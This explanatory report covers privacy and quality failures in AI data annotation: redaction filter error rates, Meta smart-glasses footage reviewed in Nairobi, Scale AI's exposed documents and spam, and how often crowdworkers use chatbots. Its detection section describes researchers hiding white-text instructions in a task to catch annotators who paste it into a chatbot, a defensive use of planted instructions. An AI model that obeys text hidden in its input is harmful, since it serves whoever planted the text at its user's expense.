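OpenAI told Cox that before contractors see conversations, it runs them through a version of its Privacy Filter, a language model that removes personal data. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* reports that the public version looks for eight kinds of data, including names, addresses and passwords, but works poorly on text that isn't in English. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and can remove too much or too little when there is little context.

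A developer can also ask a small, trusted team to read the chats first and mask whatever the software missed. OpenAI recommends human review when people use Privacy Filter on sensitive material. But screening is slow. At one minute per chat, a screener would read 2,400 in a 40-hour week. One of Meta's contractors reviewed thousands a week, so Meta might need about as many screeners as reviewers. It is cheaper to have annotators report any personal data they find, as OpenAI's instructions on Project Lily require, but by then they have already read it.

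Free text is hard for all of these methods, partly because people write carelessly. They misspell names, leave out capital letters and mention relatives by nickname. Text filters also don't remove faces from selfies. Even a filter that catches every name and number can leave enough ordinary facts to identify someone.

### An invented example

Suppose a user types this:

> I pack cheese at the creamery in Harrowmere and I start dialysis on Monday. Please write to my manager asking if I can come off nights. Sign it Ellen Marsh, 07700 900142.

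A filter set to remove names and contact details would leave this:

> I pack cheese at the creamery in Harrowmere and I start dialysis on Monday. Please write to my manager asking if I can come off nights. Sign it [NAME], [PHONE].

Suppose Harrowmere has 12,000 residents, 80 of them work at the creamery, and about one person in 2,000 is on dialysis. About six people would fit the town and the illness, and 80 would fit the employer alone. But the expected number of people on dialysis among 80 is 0.04, so it's very unlikely that anyone else at the creamery fits. A colleague would recognise Ellen at once, and a stranger might find her through a fundraising page or a story in the local paper.

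The filter could also remove the employer and the town. Presidio may not do this without extra work, since *SurrogateShield* (2026) lists organisations and locations among the items Presidio doesn't support. Removing all these details can make an answer impossible to judge, because Ellen's right to change shifts depends on the country she works in. A better version would replace "the creamery in Harrowmere" with "a food factory in England", which keeps what the annotator needs. But a person or program would have to recognise that the combination of details is risky.

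Chats like Ellen's are common. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a classifier found explicit personal health information in 21.31% of ChatGPT conversations, and users often added their age, gender or occupation to explain their question. Direct clinical identifiers, such as patient numbers, appeared in only 632 of those 38,165 health conversations (less than 2%). A filter that looked only for these identifiers would leave nearly all the health information in place.

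### Measured error rates

Researchers usually report a redaction tool's recall, the share of the personal data that it finds, and its precision, the share of its removals that are correct. A tool with low recall leaves people's personal data exposed, and one with low precision removes harmless text that annotators need.

Privacy Filter had 98.04% recall and 94.04% precision on a public test of synthetic text, according to Ben, a blogger at the software vendor Grepture. Real conversations can be much harder. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio had 74.7% recall and 25.4% precision on tutoring chats. About three in four of its removals were wrong, often because it mistook mathematical notation for personal data. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) found that a model trained specially for redaction reached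 87.6% accuracy on messages from the chat service Discord.

These rates are worse when measured per chat. If a chat contains three pieces of personal data and the tool's misses are independent, at least one piece gets through in about 6% of such chats at 98% recall, and in about 58% at 74.7% recall. A contractor who reads 2,000 of these chats a week would see personal data in more than 100 of them even with the better tool.

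Average scores can also hide the worst failures. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio found 2% of the items that appeared only partially in the text. Both language models are old, and newer ones may do better. Deciding what counts as sensitive also proved difficult. Agreement on sensitivity levels was 90.5%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, so chance could explain most of that agreement.

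### The voice assistants of 2019

Large technology companies had faced the same problem with voice recordings six years earlier. In July 2019 a Dutch-language reviewer working for a Google subcontractor gave more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings to VRT NWS, the news service of Belgium's Flemish public broadcaster. VRT found that 153 of them were made even though nobody had said the wake phrase. Google had separated the recordings from users' accounts, but some speakers had said their addresses. VRT traced several speakers, who recognised their own voices.

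Google said the reviewer had broken its data security rules and that reviewers heard about 0.2% of recordings. It paused human review worldwide and apologised that September. It then asked existing users to confirm that they agreed to human review before it would use their recordings again. It also promised to strengthen its privacy filters and automatically delete more accidental recordings.

Later in July 2019, a contractor told the Guardian that people grading Siri, Apple's assistant, regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. The contractor said the recordings came with location, contact details and app data, much as Meta later supplied background information with some chats. Apple replied that graders heard less than 1% of daily requests and that it didn't link those requests to users' Apple IDs. According to the Guardian's report, which Smith recalls, Apple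 had no specific procedures for sensitive recordings.

Apple suspended the grading in August 2019 and apologised later that month. It stopped keeping Siri recordings by default and restarted grading that autumn only for users who opted in. It also allowed only its own employees, not outside contractors, to listen to the recordings. Apple continued to use computer-generated transcripts of what people had said.

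Google didn't apply its stricter rule for recordings to typed chats. When it launched Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, in 2023, it saved adults' conversations by default and let trained reviewers read some of them. In 2019, Facebook also paused a programme in which contractors transcribed users' audio without knowing how the company had obtained it. The company, now called Meta, again uses outside vendors to review voice recordings, including those from its smart glasses.

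## Footage from Meta's smart glasses reviewed in Nairobi, 2026

Meta's smart glasses look like ordinary eyewear but have a camera, microphones and a connection to Meta AI. Meta sells them with the eyewear company Luxottica, mostly under the Ray-Ban brand. In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that annotators in Nairobi were watching some of the footage the glasses recorded. The annotators worked in an office run by Sama rather than as freelancers at home.

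ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses* reports that the papers spoke to more than 30 Sama employees. Their job was to label everyday things such as plants and vehicles so that Meta's models could learn to recognise them. Workers said they also saw bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One said of the people in these clips, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

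Thirty employees are many more sources than the four contractors behind the 2025 story about Meta AI chats, although some of the 30 may have worked on other projects. Their accounts are good evidence that intimate footage reached annotators, but they don't establish how often. Meta sold more than seven million pairs of the glasses in 2025, so even a rare kind of recording could reach annotators regularly.

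### From a question to an annotator's screen

A wearer says "Hey Meta" and asks about something in view, such as a plant they want to identify. The glasses take a photo, which Meta AI uses to answer. Meta may later have people review the material to improve its products. Reviewers at Sama described and labelled what it showed.

The glasses can take a photo without the wearer meaning to. According to UploadVR, a news site for virtual reality hardware, an update made ordinary questions more likely to trigger the camera. If the glasses mishear something as "Hey Meta", they are now much more likely to capture an image by accident. In the US and Canada, a feature called Live AI lets the wearer hold a continuous conversation with the assistant and can also capture video.

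Meta hasn't published how often its glasses take accidental photos or what share of those photos it sends for review. If seven million pairs of glasses each took one accidental photo a month, they would take 84 million a year. If Meta sent 0.2% of them for review, the share of voice recordings that Google said its reviewers heard in 2019, annotators would see 168,000 accidental photos a year.

The workers also described videos, which accidental photos can't explain. Some may have come from Live AI sessions that the wearer forgot to end, and others may have been recorded deliberately and then shared with Meta AI. Workers who watched a clip didn't necessarily know why Meta had it.

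Reports also differ on whether wearers agreed to have their footage reviewed. Fortune (2026) says the footage came from users who opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder reports that the terms let Meta share the data with third parties and that users can't turn the processing off. *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026) includes Meta's reply that subcontractors review only content that users choose to share.

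These accounts are compatible if asking Meta AI about a photo counts as choosing to share it. A wearer could then keep a photo from reviewers only by not using the glasses' main AI feature on it. It would also be hard to say that a wearer chose to share a photo taken by accident.

Meta says it filters the data to help remove identifying information. The Swedish papers' sources said that face blurring sometimes failed, and members of the European Parliament (2026) raised this in a written question to the European Commission. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* says that nobody anonymised the footage before review. The claim that blurring sometimes failed is more plausible, since it fits both Meta's statement and the workers' accounts. Even perfect blurring would hide only faces. A video of someone undressing is still intimate without the face, and a tattoo or a familiar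 bedroom could identify the person to anyone who knows them.

### What a secured office can control

Sama has told reporters that it controls access to its buildings, keeps personal devices off its production floors and runs background checks on staff. Such measures are meant to stop annotators from copying material, for example by photographing a screen.

In December 2022 MIT Technology Review reported on 15 images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent footage to Scale AI for labelling, and gig workers in Venezuela had posted the images in private online groups. iRobot said the testers had signed agreements to share their data, though some later told the magazine that they felt misled. A secured office would probably have prevented the leak, or at least made it much harder.

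The Nairobi workers described what they had seen, but the reports on the case don't accuse them of taking footage out of the building, so Sama's controls against copying may have worked as intended. Those controls didn't protect the person filmed in the bathroom, whose privacy was lost as soon as an annotator opened the clip. An auditor could check all of the site's physical and login security without asking whether the footage should have been there.

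Meta had more control than Sama over which images reached annotators. It could discard a photo when the software gave a low confidence score that the wearer had said "Hey Meta", or ask wearers before sending a particular photo for review. It could also use an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, to hold back nudity. If 1% of items were intimate, the classifier caught 98% of them, and an annotator labeled 1,000 items a day, the annotator would still see an intimate image about once a week. The classifier would also remove some harmless beach photos, and Meta would need someone to label examples of nudity to train it.

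The Next Web reports that the workers had no way to flag footage they thought someone had recorded without consent, and that they risked their jobs if they refused to label it. A reporting button would have been cheap to build, and Meta could have used the reports to count how often its filters failed. OpenAI already tells its contractors on Project Lily to report personal data.

Strict security also makes it harder for workers to prove a complaint. An annotator shouldn't copy a stranger's intimate video, even as evidence, so a regulator or journalist has only the annotator's description unless the company opens its records.

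### Bystanders

The camera faces away from the wearer, who appears in the footage only in a mirror or after taking the glasses off. When workers describe someone walking out of a bathroom naked, they probably mean a partner or relative of the person who accepted Meta's terms. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg includes intimate partners and household members among those who never agreed to take part.

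Unlike careless chatbot users, bystanders can't protect themselves by reading the privacy policy, leaving out a phone number or quitting the service. Better consent screens for wearers wouldn't give bystanders any of these options.

Meta's main safeguard for bystanders is a small white light that blinks when the glasses take a photo or video. In *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, Soares (2026) cites a study by HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against digital violence. The study found that 61% of adults didn't correctly recognise the light as a recording signal, and that 65% couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Even people who recognise the signal can't tell from it that an annotator abroad might watch the footage.

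Objecting afterwards is also hard. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that a bystander would have to notice the recording, then walk up to the wearer and ask them to delete it. If Meta had already sent the footage to a vendor, the wearer couldn't be sure of deleting every copy.

European regulators have begun to put the responsibility on companies. The Hamburg data protection authority concluded in September 2026 that wearers may generally record only close family and friends, and that Meta will usually lack a legal basis for training on recordings of anyone else, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026). The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national regulators, issued its own statement on 13 October. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the board wants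 manufacturers and AI providers, rather than wearers, to inform bystanders, perhaps with brighter lights, sounds or phone alerts.

Companies could try to train AI on bystanders' images without consent by relying on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their own reasons against the rights of the people affected. The board also said this ground would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training. But its statement isn't binding and doesn't name any manufacturer, and EU law may become more permissive. The European Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to the use of personal data in AI, but in October the member states backed a text that would sometimes let a company continue despite an objection.

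### Inquiries and lawsuits

The British and Irish data protection authorities wrote to Meta in early March 2026 to ask how it protected the footage. In Kenya, a digital rights group called the Oversight Lab asked the data protection commissioner to investigate whether Meta was using footage unlawfully for training, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta’s smart glasses footage investigated*. The commissioner's office confirmed on 31 March that it had started an investigation and would publish its findings (Tongola, 2026, *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses*). The Kenyan inquiry could be especially informative because the footage review took place in Kenya. Two Democratic US senators have also opened an inquiry, which covers both users and bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*.

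By late 2026, much of the action in Europe concerned the sale of the glasses. On 19 November, the Dutch data protection authority advised consumers to hold off buying AI camera glasses for general use. A week later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December. In Germany, the federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban on 24 November, arguing that buyers weren't told that using the glasses in public could breach privacy law. Most of these actions concern covert filming, whether or not annotators see the footage. The Dutch request for a ban on training is the most closely related to the review in Nairobi.

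In the main US case, *Bartone v. Meta*, two buyers sued Meta and Luxottica in federal court in California on 4 March 2026 over advertising that described the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". By 26 March, the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) had 19 named plaintiffs. The separate *Stearns v Meta Samasource and Luxottica complaint* (2026) also names Sama as a defendant, which could test whether a vendor is liable for reviewing what its client sends.

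On 31 August the *Bartone* plaintiffs amended their complaint again to add bystanders. Buyers can argue that advertising misled them, but bystanders didn't buy anything and have to argue that Meta violated their privacy. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, quotes the plaintiffs' argument that even a bystander who agrees to be filmed can't have consented to inspection "by persons overseas", because nobody disclosed it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, writes that the suit could cover millions of bystanders.

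Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them, and that it may review data from people who use Meta AI, as many other companies do. Meta therefore accepts that human review happens but denies doing anything unlawful. As of early September, nobody had proved the allegations in court. Later that month, MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) relayed a Los Angeles Times report that more than 70 users were suing Meta.

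The plaintiffs may struggle to show that annotators saw footage of them in particular. Only Meta and Sama are likely to have logs of who opened which clip, and those logs may not include the names of the people in the clip. A wearer could at least ask Meta to search by account, but a bystander would need to know who was wearing the glasses and when.

### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees in Nairobi six days' notice of redundancy. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that most of them worked on the Meta contract.

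Meta said Sama "don't meet our standards", but wouldn't specify which standards or when it had made that judgement. Sama said it was surprised and had never heard of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers who spoke out, and that the standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta hasn't responded to that allegation, according to The Next Web.

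HapaKenya (2026) suggests another motive, the growing legal and regulatory pressure on both companies. Sama moderated Facebook posts until it gave up that work in 2023, and its former moderators have been in court with Sama and Meta since 2022, as the Ohio broadcaster WHIO notes. Meta may have decided that working with Sama caused too much trouble.

The timing makes it likely that the investigation contributed to the decision, but it doesn't prove retaliation. Meta could have looked into Sama because of the articles and found real failings. It could also have regarded the interviews as a breach of confidentiality, in which case Meta and Wambalo would be describing the same decision in different words. A dated audit that listed specific failures would support Meta's account. Evidence that Meta sent the same kind of footage to another vendor with no better filtering would suggest that it objected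 more to the publicity than to what the annotators saw.

The *Bartone* plaintiffs allege more specifically that workers who raised concerns were fired, according to MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026). That would mean someone singled out those workers, whereas the redundancies affected everyone on the contract, including people who had never spoken to a journalist.

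For other annotators, the effect may be much the same whatever Meta's motive was. Someone who sees footage that shouldn't be there now has reason to fear that reporting it could lead to hundreds of colleagues losing their jobs. Vendors have a similar reason to discourage complaints, since one client can provide work for most of an office. Rules that stop an employer from punishing a whistleblower may not help much if the client leaves.

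A developer could reduce this risk by letting annotators report privacy problems to its own privacy staff without going through a supervisor at the vendor. It could also promise in the contract that such reports won't count as breaches of confidentiality, and agree to a longer notice period so that workers don't lose their income within a week. The developer would also benefit, because annotators are often the first people to see that a filter has failed.

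## Scale AI's public documents and unqualified workers, 2023 to 2025

The main weaknesses at Scale AI were in how the vendor ran its own projects, whereas in both Meta cases annotators saw material that the developer had sent them. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale had left confidential documents about its work for Google, Meta and xAI open to the public. Around the same time, the magazine Inc. reported that unqualified workers had flooded an earlier Google project with worthless answers. Both stories came out soon after Meta bought 49% of Scale, a purchase that gave rival developers a separate reason to leave.

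### Documents open to anyone with the link

Business Insider reporters reviewed 85 Google Docs, totaling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. Scale used the documents to run projects, and they contained instructions for annotators, training data and notes on workers. Some were labeled "confidential", and outsiders could edit some of them, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

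The Google files included at least seven confidential instruction manuals. They described what Google thought was wrong with Bard, such as its trouble with complicated questions, and how annotators should correct it. Files for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included about 700 prompts meant to improve its chatbot's conversation, on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse. The project was code-named Xylophone, but the reporters could still identify the client. Meta's files linked to recordings of good and bad speech, which showed how expressive Meta wanted its voice products to be.

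The manuals showed that Bard struggled with hard questions, which anyone could find out by using it. They also showed which weaknesses Google was paying to fix and what the company considered a good answer, which is much more useful to a competitor.

Business Insider also found spreadsheets with the names and private email addresses of thousands of annotators. One, titled "Good and Bad Folks", sorted dozens of people into high-quality workers and suspected cheats. A stranger could have used these lists to email annotators, pose as a project manager and ask for their passwords. An annotator wrongly listed as a cheat could also have lost work over an accusation that anyone with the link could read.

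Link sharing is convenient for a company like Scale. It had about 1,200 employees in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Scale AI*, and far more contractors, who joined and left projects within weeks and mostly used their own email accounts. Google Docs lets an owner restrict a file to named accounts, but then someone has to add each newcomer and remove each leaver. If the owner instead opens the file to anyone who has the link, a manager can paste the link into a chat and several hundred people can start work within minutes.

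But the link still works after an annotator leaves, and for anyone they forward it to. Google Docs also shows visitors to a public file as anonymous unless they have been given access by name, so Scale would have struggled to find out who had read what. It could have avoided most of these problems by giving each project a mailing group and sharing the files only with that group. Removing an annotator's address from the group would then have ended their access to all of the project's files.

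Editable instructions are a risk to the model as well as to confidentiality. If someone changed "mark down answers that guess" to "mark down answers that admit doubt", annotators would follow the new rule in good faith, and reviewers working from the same document would approve the results. Business Insider didn't report that anyone had done this, or that anyone had stolen data through the open files.

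Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages. That closed the open links but did not remove copies people had already made.

### Spam on Google's chatbot project

Inc. reported on Bulba Experts, a programme that ran between March 2023 and April 2024. Bulba was Scale's code name for Bard. The programme was supposed to employ specialists, and many tasks called for an advanced degree. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises the internal documents that Inc. obtained, in which Scale staff complained of "spam" from contributors, which they described as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

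Former contractors told Inc. that weak vetting let the spammers in. One, who had managed a queue of work on Remotasks, a platform that Scale owns, said nobody ran background checks or verified degrees, even when the client required it. The manager said the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the queue, where they spammed every task. Another former contributor said of the programme, "They had no authentication at the beginning" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025).

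According to the former contractors, many spammers were paid anyway because too few people were checking the work. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect text written by ChatGPT.

Scale's memos and guidelines also called for refusing or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, reports that Scale cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Spam may have been one reason. A country ban is a poor filter because it removes every honest worker in the country, while a determined spammer can use a VPN or someone else's account.

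Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company's safeguards caught and removed spam before customers received any work. He thus disputed that spam reached Google, but didn't deny that contributors submitted it. The memos and the contractors' accounts are good evidence of a serious spam problem inside Scale, but weaker evidence of damage to Bard, because a queue manager sees what workers submit and not necessarily what Scale delivers. Scale or Google could settle the question by rechecking a random sample of the delivered answers.

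### How careless work damages a model

The effect of bad feedback depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. A reward model typically turns that preference rate, p, into a gap between the two answers' scores:

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

When A wins 80% of the time, the gap is 1.39. If a fifth of the labels come from people clicking at random, A wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%), and the gap shrinks to 1.05. The reward model still scores the right answer higher, but by a smaller margin, and the developer needs more labels to be sure of close cases.

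Errors that all favour the same kind of answer can reverse the result. Suppose a fifth of annotators always pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, while the rest judge honestly and prefer a concise answer to a padded one 60% of the time. The concise answer then wins only 48% of comparisons (0.8 × 60%), so the reward model learns to favour padding and the main model learns to produce it.

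Bad sample answers harm the model more directly, because it learns to imitate them. In a set as small as InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts, a few hundred confident falsehoods would be a noticeable share. The fake "thought processes" on Google's project were especially wasteful. An expert's written reasoning can teach a model how a specialist approaches a problem, but when a spammer pastes in ChatGPT's reasoning, Google pays expert rates for a competitor's output.

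Bad work can be expensive even when the buyer catches it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, mainly for inattention. It still had to pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who called themselves English-language experts (80.8% against 68.5%), though the student sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

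Machine-written feedback isn't always worse. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to summarise medical abstracts. Summaries that a classifier judged to be machine-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the rest. But they were more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the rest.

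That sameness matters most when a developer wants to know what people think. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked Americans how drone operators should handle data about them. About 30% of the answers that seemed to be written by people included a request to delete the data, compared with 11% of those that seemed to come from a chatbot. A developer who trained a model on the chatbot-like answers would underestimate how much people care about deletion.

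Developers already use AI models to provide some feedback, so a machine-written label isn't necessarily harmful. In those cases, the developer can choose the model, test it for bias and pay a fraction of a cent per label. But when an annotator secretly pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer can do none of this and counts the answer as independent evidence of human judgement.

### How often annotators use chatbots

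The best-known estimates of how many crowd workers use language models are from 2023. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an open crowd platform, used one to summarise medical abstracts. A few weeks later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and estimated that about a third of the summaries were machine-written. The researchers chose this task partly because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, which invites cheating. The figures are therefore a poor guide to other tasks, and later work has largely superseded them.

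The newest measurement is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found that ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%. The rate didn't rise detectably between December 2022 and February 2026. To avoid guessing from writing style, they asked 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly for their ChatGPT histories and work records, then looked for conversations that took place during a task. A language model classified the conversations, and its classifications agreed reasonably well with a human check of 100 submissions (a kappa of 0.76).

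A much higher share of workers, 68%, had done this at some point. People seem reluctant to admit it, or forget. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% said they had ever used AI on a study, and the figure rose only to 14% with a method that hid individual answers. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of everyone surveyed would have used it on a study at some point (0.63 × 0.68). Workers have admitted AI use more often in other surveys, including one described by Stanford Graduate School of Business in which about a third of some 800 Prolific workers said they had used AI on open-ended questions.

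Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and leaving them out would cut the overall rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same share as for unassisted ones. They also paid for all 60 decided cases in which the instructions clearly banned AI.

The 1% figure does not apply directly to the work that AI developers buy. Sehgal and colleagues found more assistance on longer and better-paid tasks, and they excluded tasks that took over two hours. Expert marketplaces sell long, well-paid tasks, some of which take a specialist most of a day. The study also counted only ChatGPT, although three quarters of the 408 participants used another chatbot at least monthly. On the other hand, choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate, and vendors may supervise annotators more closely than researchers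 do.

In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the true Prolific rate could easily be as low as 2% or as high as 19%, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or that one person was running several accounts.

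Tasks completed entirely by software appear to be rarer. In a study by Prolific staff and academics, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers looked automated, compared with around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined to take part, objected that outsiders couldn't verify the results without access to the detector.

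There is less evidence about preference labels, but one case closely resembles the work developers buy. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers recruited people through an annotation service to choose the better of two AI-written research plans, and caught one annotator using a language model during the pilot. Time pressure may be a better explanation than dishonesty for why the Brazilian fact-checkers Dias interviewed used ChatGPT.

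### Catching machine-written answers

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed machine-written answers, and most of those researchers relied on an AI-like style or suspiciously fast work to spot them. The paper concludes that nobody can yet reliably tell crowdworkers' own free-text answers from AI-assisted ones. ZeroGPT was therefore a weak basis for deciding which workers Scale should pay.

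Speed can also be a misleading sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Records of copying and pasting worked better. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open-ended question. They also flagged people who admitted using AI. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button on ChatGPT's page, and deleted those words before submitting. Two human raters who saw only the answers missed 11 of the people flagged this way and suspected six others. Nobody knew for certain who had used AI, so these comparisons measure how far the methods agree, not how accurate they are.

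Blocking paste altogether had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. Some had apparently disabled the survey's tracking code. In addition, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Blocking paste also removes the best evidence of cheating. Asking people not to use AI may help more with workers who are mostly honest. None of the 50 Prolific participants who received that request showed signs of using AI.

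To catch annotators using chatbots, the researchers on the research-plan project added instructions in white text on a white background. An annotator wouldn't see the text, but a chatbot would read it if the annotator pasted in the whole task, and its response might then reveal that it had been used. An annotator who types out the question or notices the hidden text can avoid detection.

None of these methods helps much with a preference label, where the whole answer may be a single click. More than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included ratings, choices or other fixed answers, but Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers checks only open-ended ones. Ordinary agreement scores also can't detect people who copy answers from the same chatbot.

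Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way around this. The buyer first has a chatbot answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, the buyer checks whether two annotators' answers match more often when they answer the same question than when they answer different ones.

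Suppose a chatbot prefers answer A to answer B on each of 100 questions, but A contains an error on 20 of them. Two careful annotators both choose B on those 20 questions and A on the other 80, so they agree 100% of the time on the same question. If the buyer instead compares one annotator's choice on one question with the other's choice on a randomly chosen question, they agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The 32-point difference reflects the errors the annotators noticed and the chatbot missed. An annotator who copies the chatbot always chooses A and matches a careful colleague 80% of the time, whether the questions are the same or randomly paired, so the difference is zero.

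This method needs several labels per question and a chatbot that answers much like the one the cheating workers use. It works against people who copy or click at random on some of their tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail against someone who does the work properly and then changes selected answers, as someone deliberately planting false labels would.

A few workers account for most AI use on Prolific, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend keeping records of each worker's quality across many studies. A vendor is well placed to do this because it sees the same person's work for several clients. But the records would need to be more accurate than a spreadsheet of good and bad folks, and workers would need a way to challenge them.

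### When a competitor owns the vendor

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang. Scale had been working for several of Meta's competitors. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* lists safety data and product plans among the things such customers give Scale. Meta could have used this material to work out what its rivals would release next.

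Scale could bar Meta's staff from other clients' projects, and contracts can forbid Scale from passing on those clients' data. These measures protect files better than they protect what people already know. Wang had led Scale as its clients' orders grew, and access controls could not remove his knowledge of what they had wanted. Even the size of an order is informative. A sudden request for thousands of hours of spoken Hindi reveals a good deal about a developer's plans, even to someone who never opens a confidential file.

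Ownership also creates a conflict of interest. If two clients want the same 50 cardiologists in the same week, a vendor largely owned by one of them has a reason to put that client first. The other client would find such favoritism very hard to prove, because it would see only slower or slightly worse work.

Google reacted most strongly to Meta's investment in Scale. *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* (Sacra) describes Google as Scale's largest customer. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 but pulled back, and Landymore reports that the two companies parted after the deal. OpenAI also confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, but its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that this had begun before the investment, that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI wanted more specialised providers. The deal was probably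 decisive for Google but may only have confirmed OpenAI's earlier decision.

*How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* says that many AI developers stopped working with Scale after the investment, and that Mercor was among the competitors that benefited. Sacra argues that because vendors offer similar work, being independent of any developer became the quickest way to win orders.

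A developer can prepare for such a purchase by including a change-of-control clause in the contract, which lets it leave if a competitor buys a large stake in the vendor and can require the vendor to delete the developer's material. The clause should set a threshold well below half, since one that applied only to majority purchases would not cover Meta's 49% stake. Splitting sensitive projects among vendors also limits what a new owner could learn from any one of them, but more companies then hold some of the developer's material.

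## Bought worker accounts and the monitoring meant to stop them

Some of the spammers on Google's chatbot project came back after Scale removed them. A removed worker can return by using someone else's account, and people trade such accounts openly on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts for AI training work, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider told it about the trade, but sellers kept advertising "verified" accounts.

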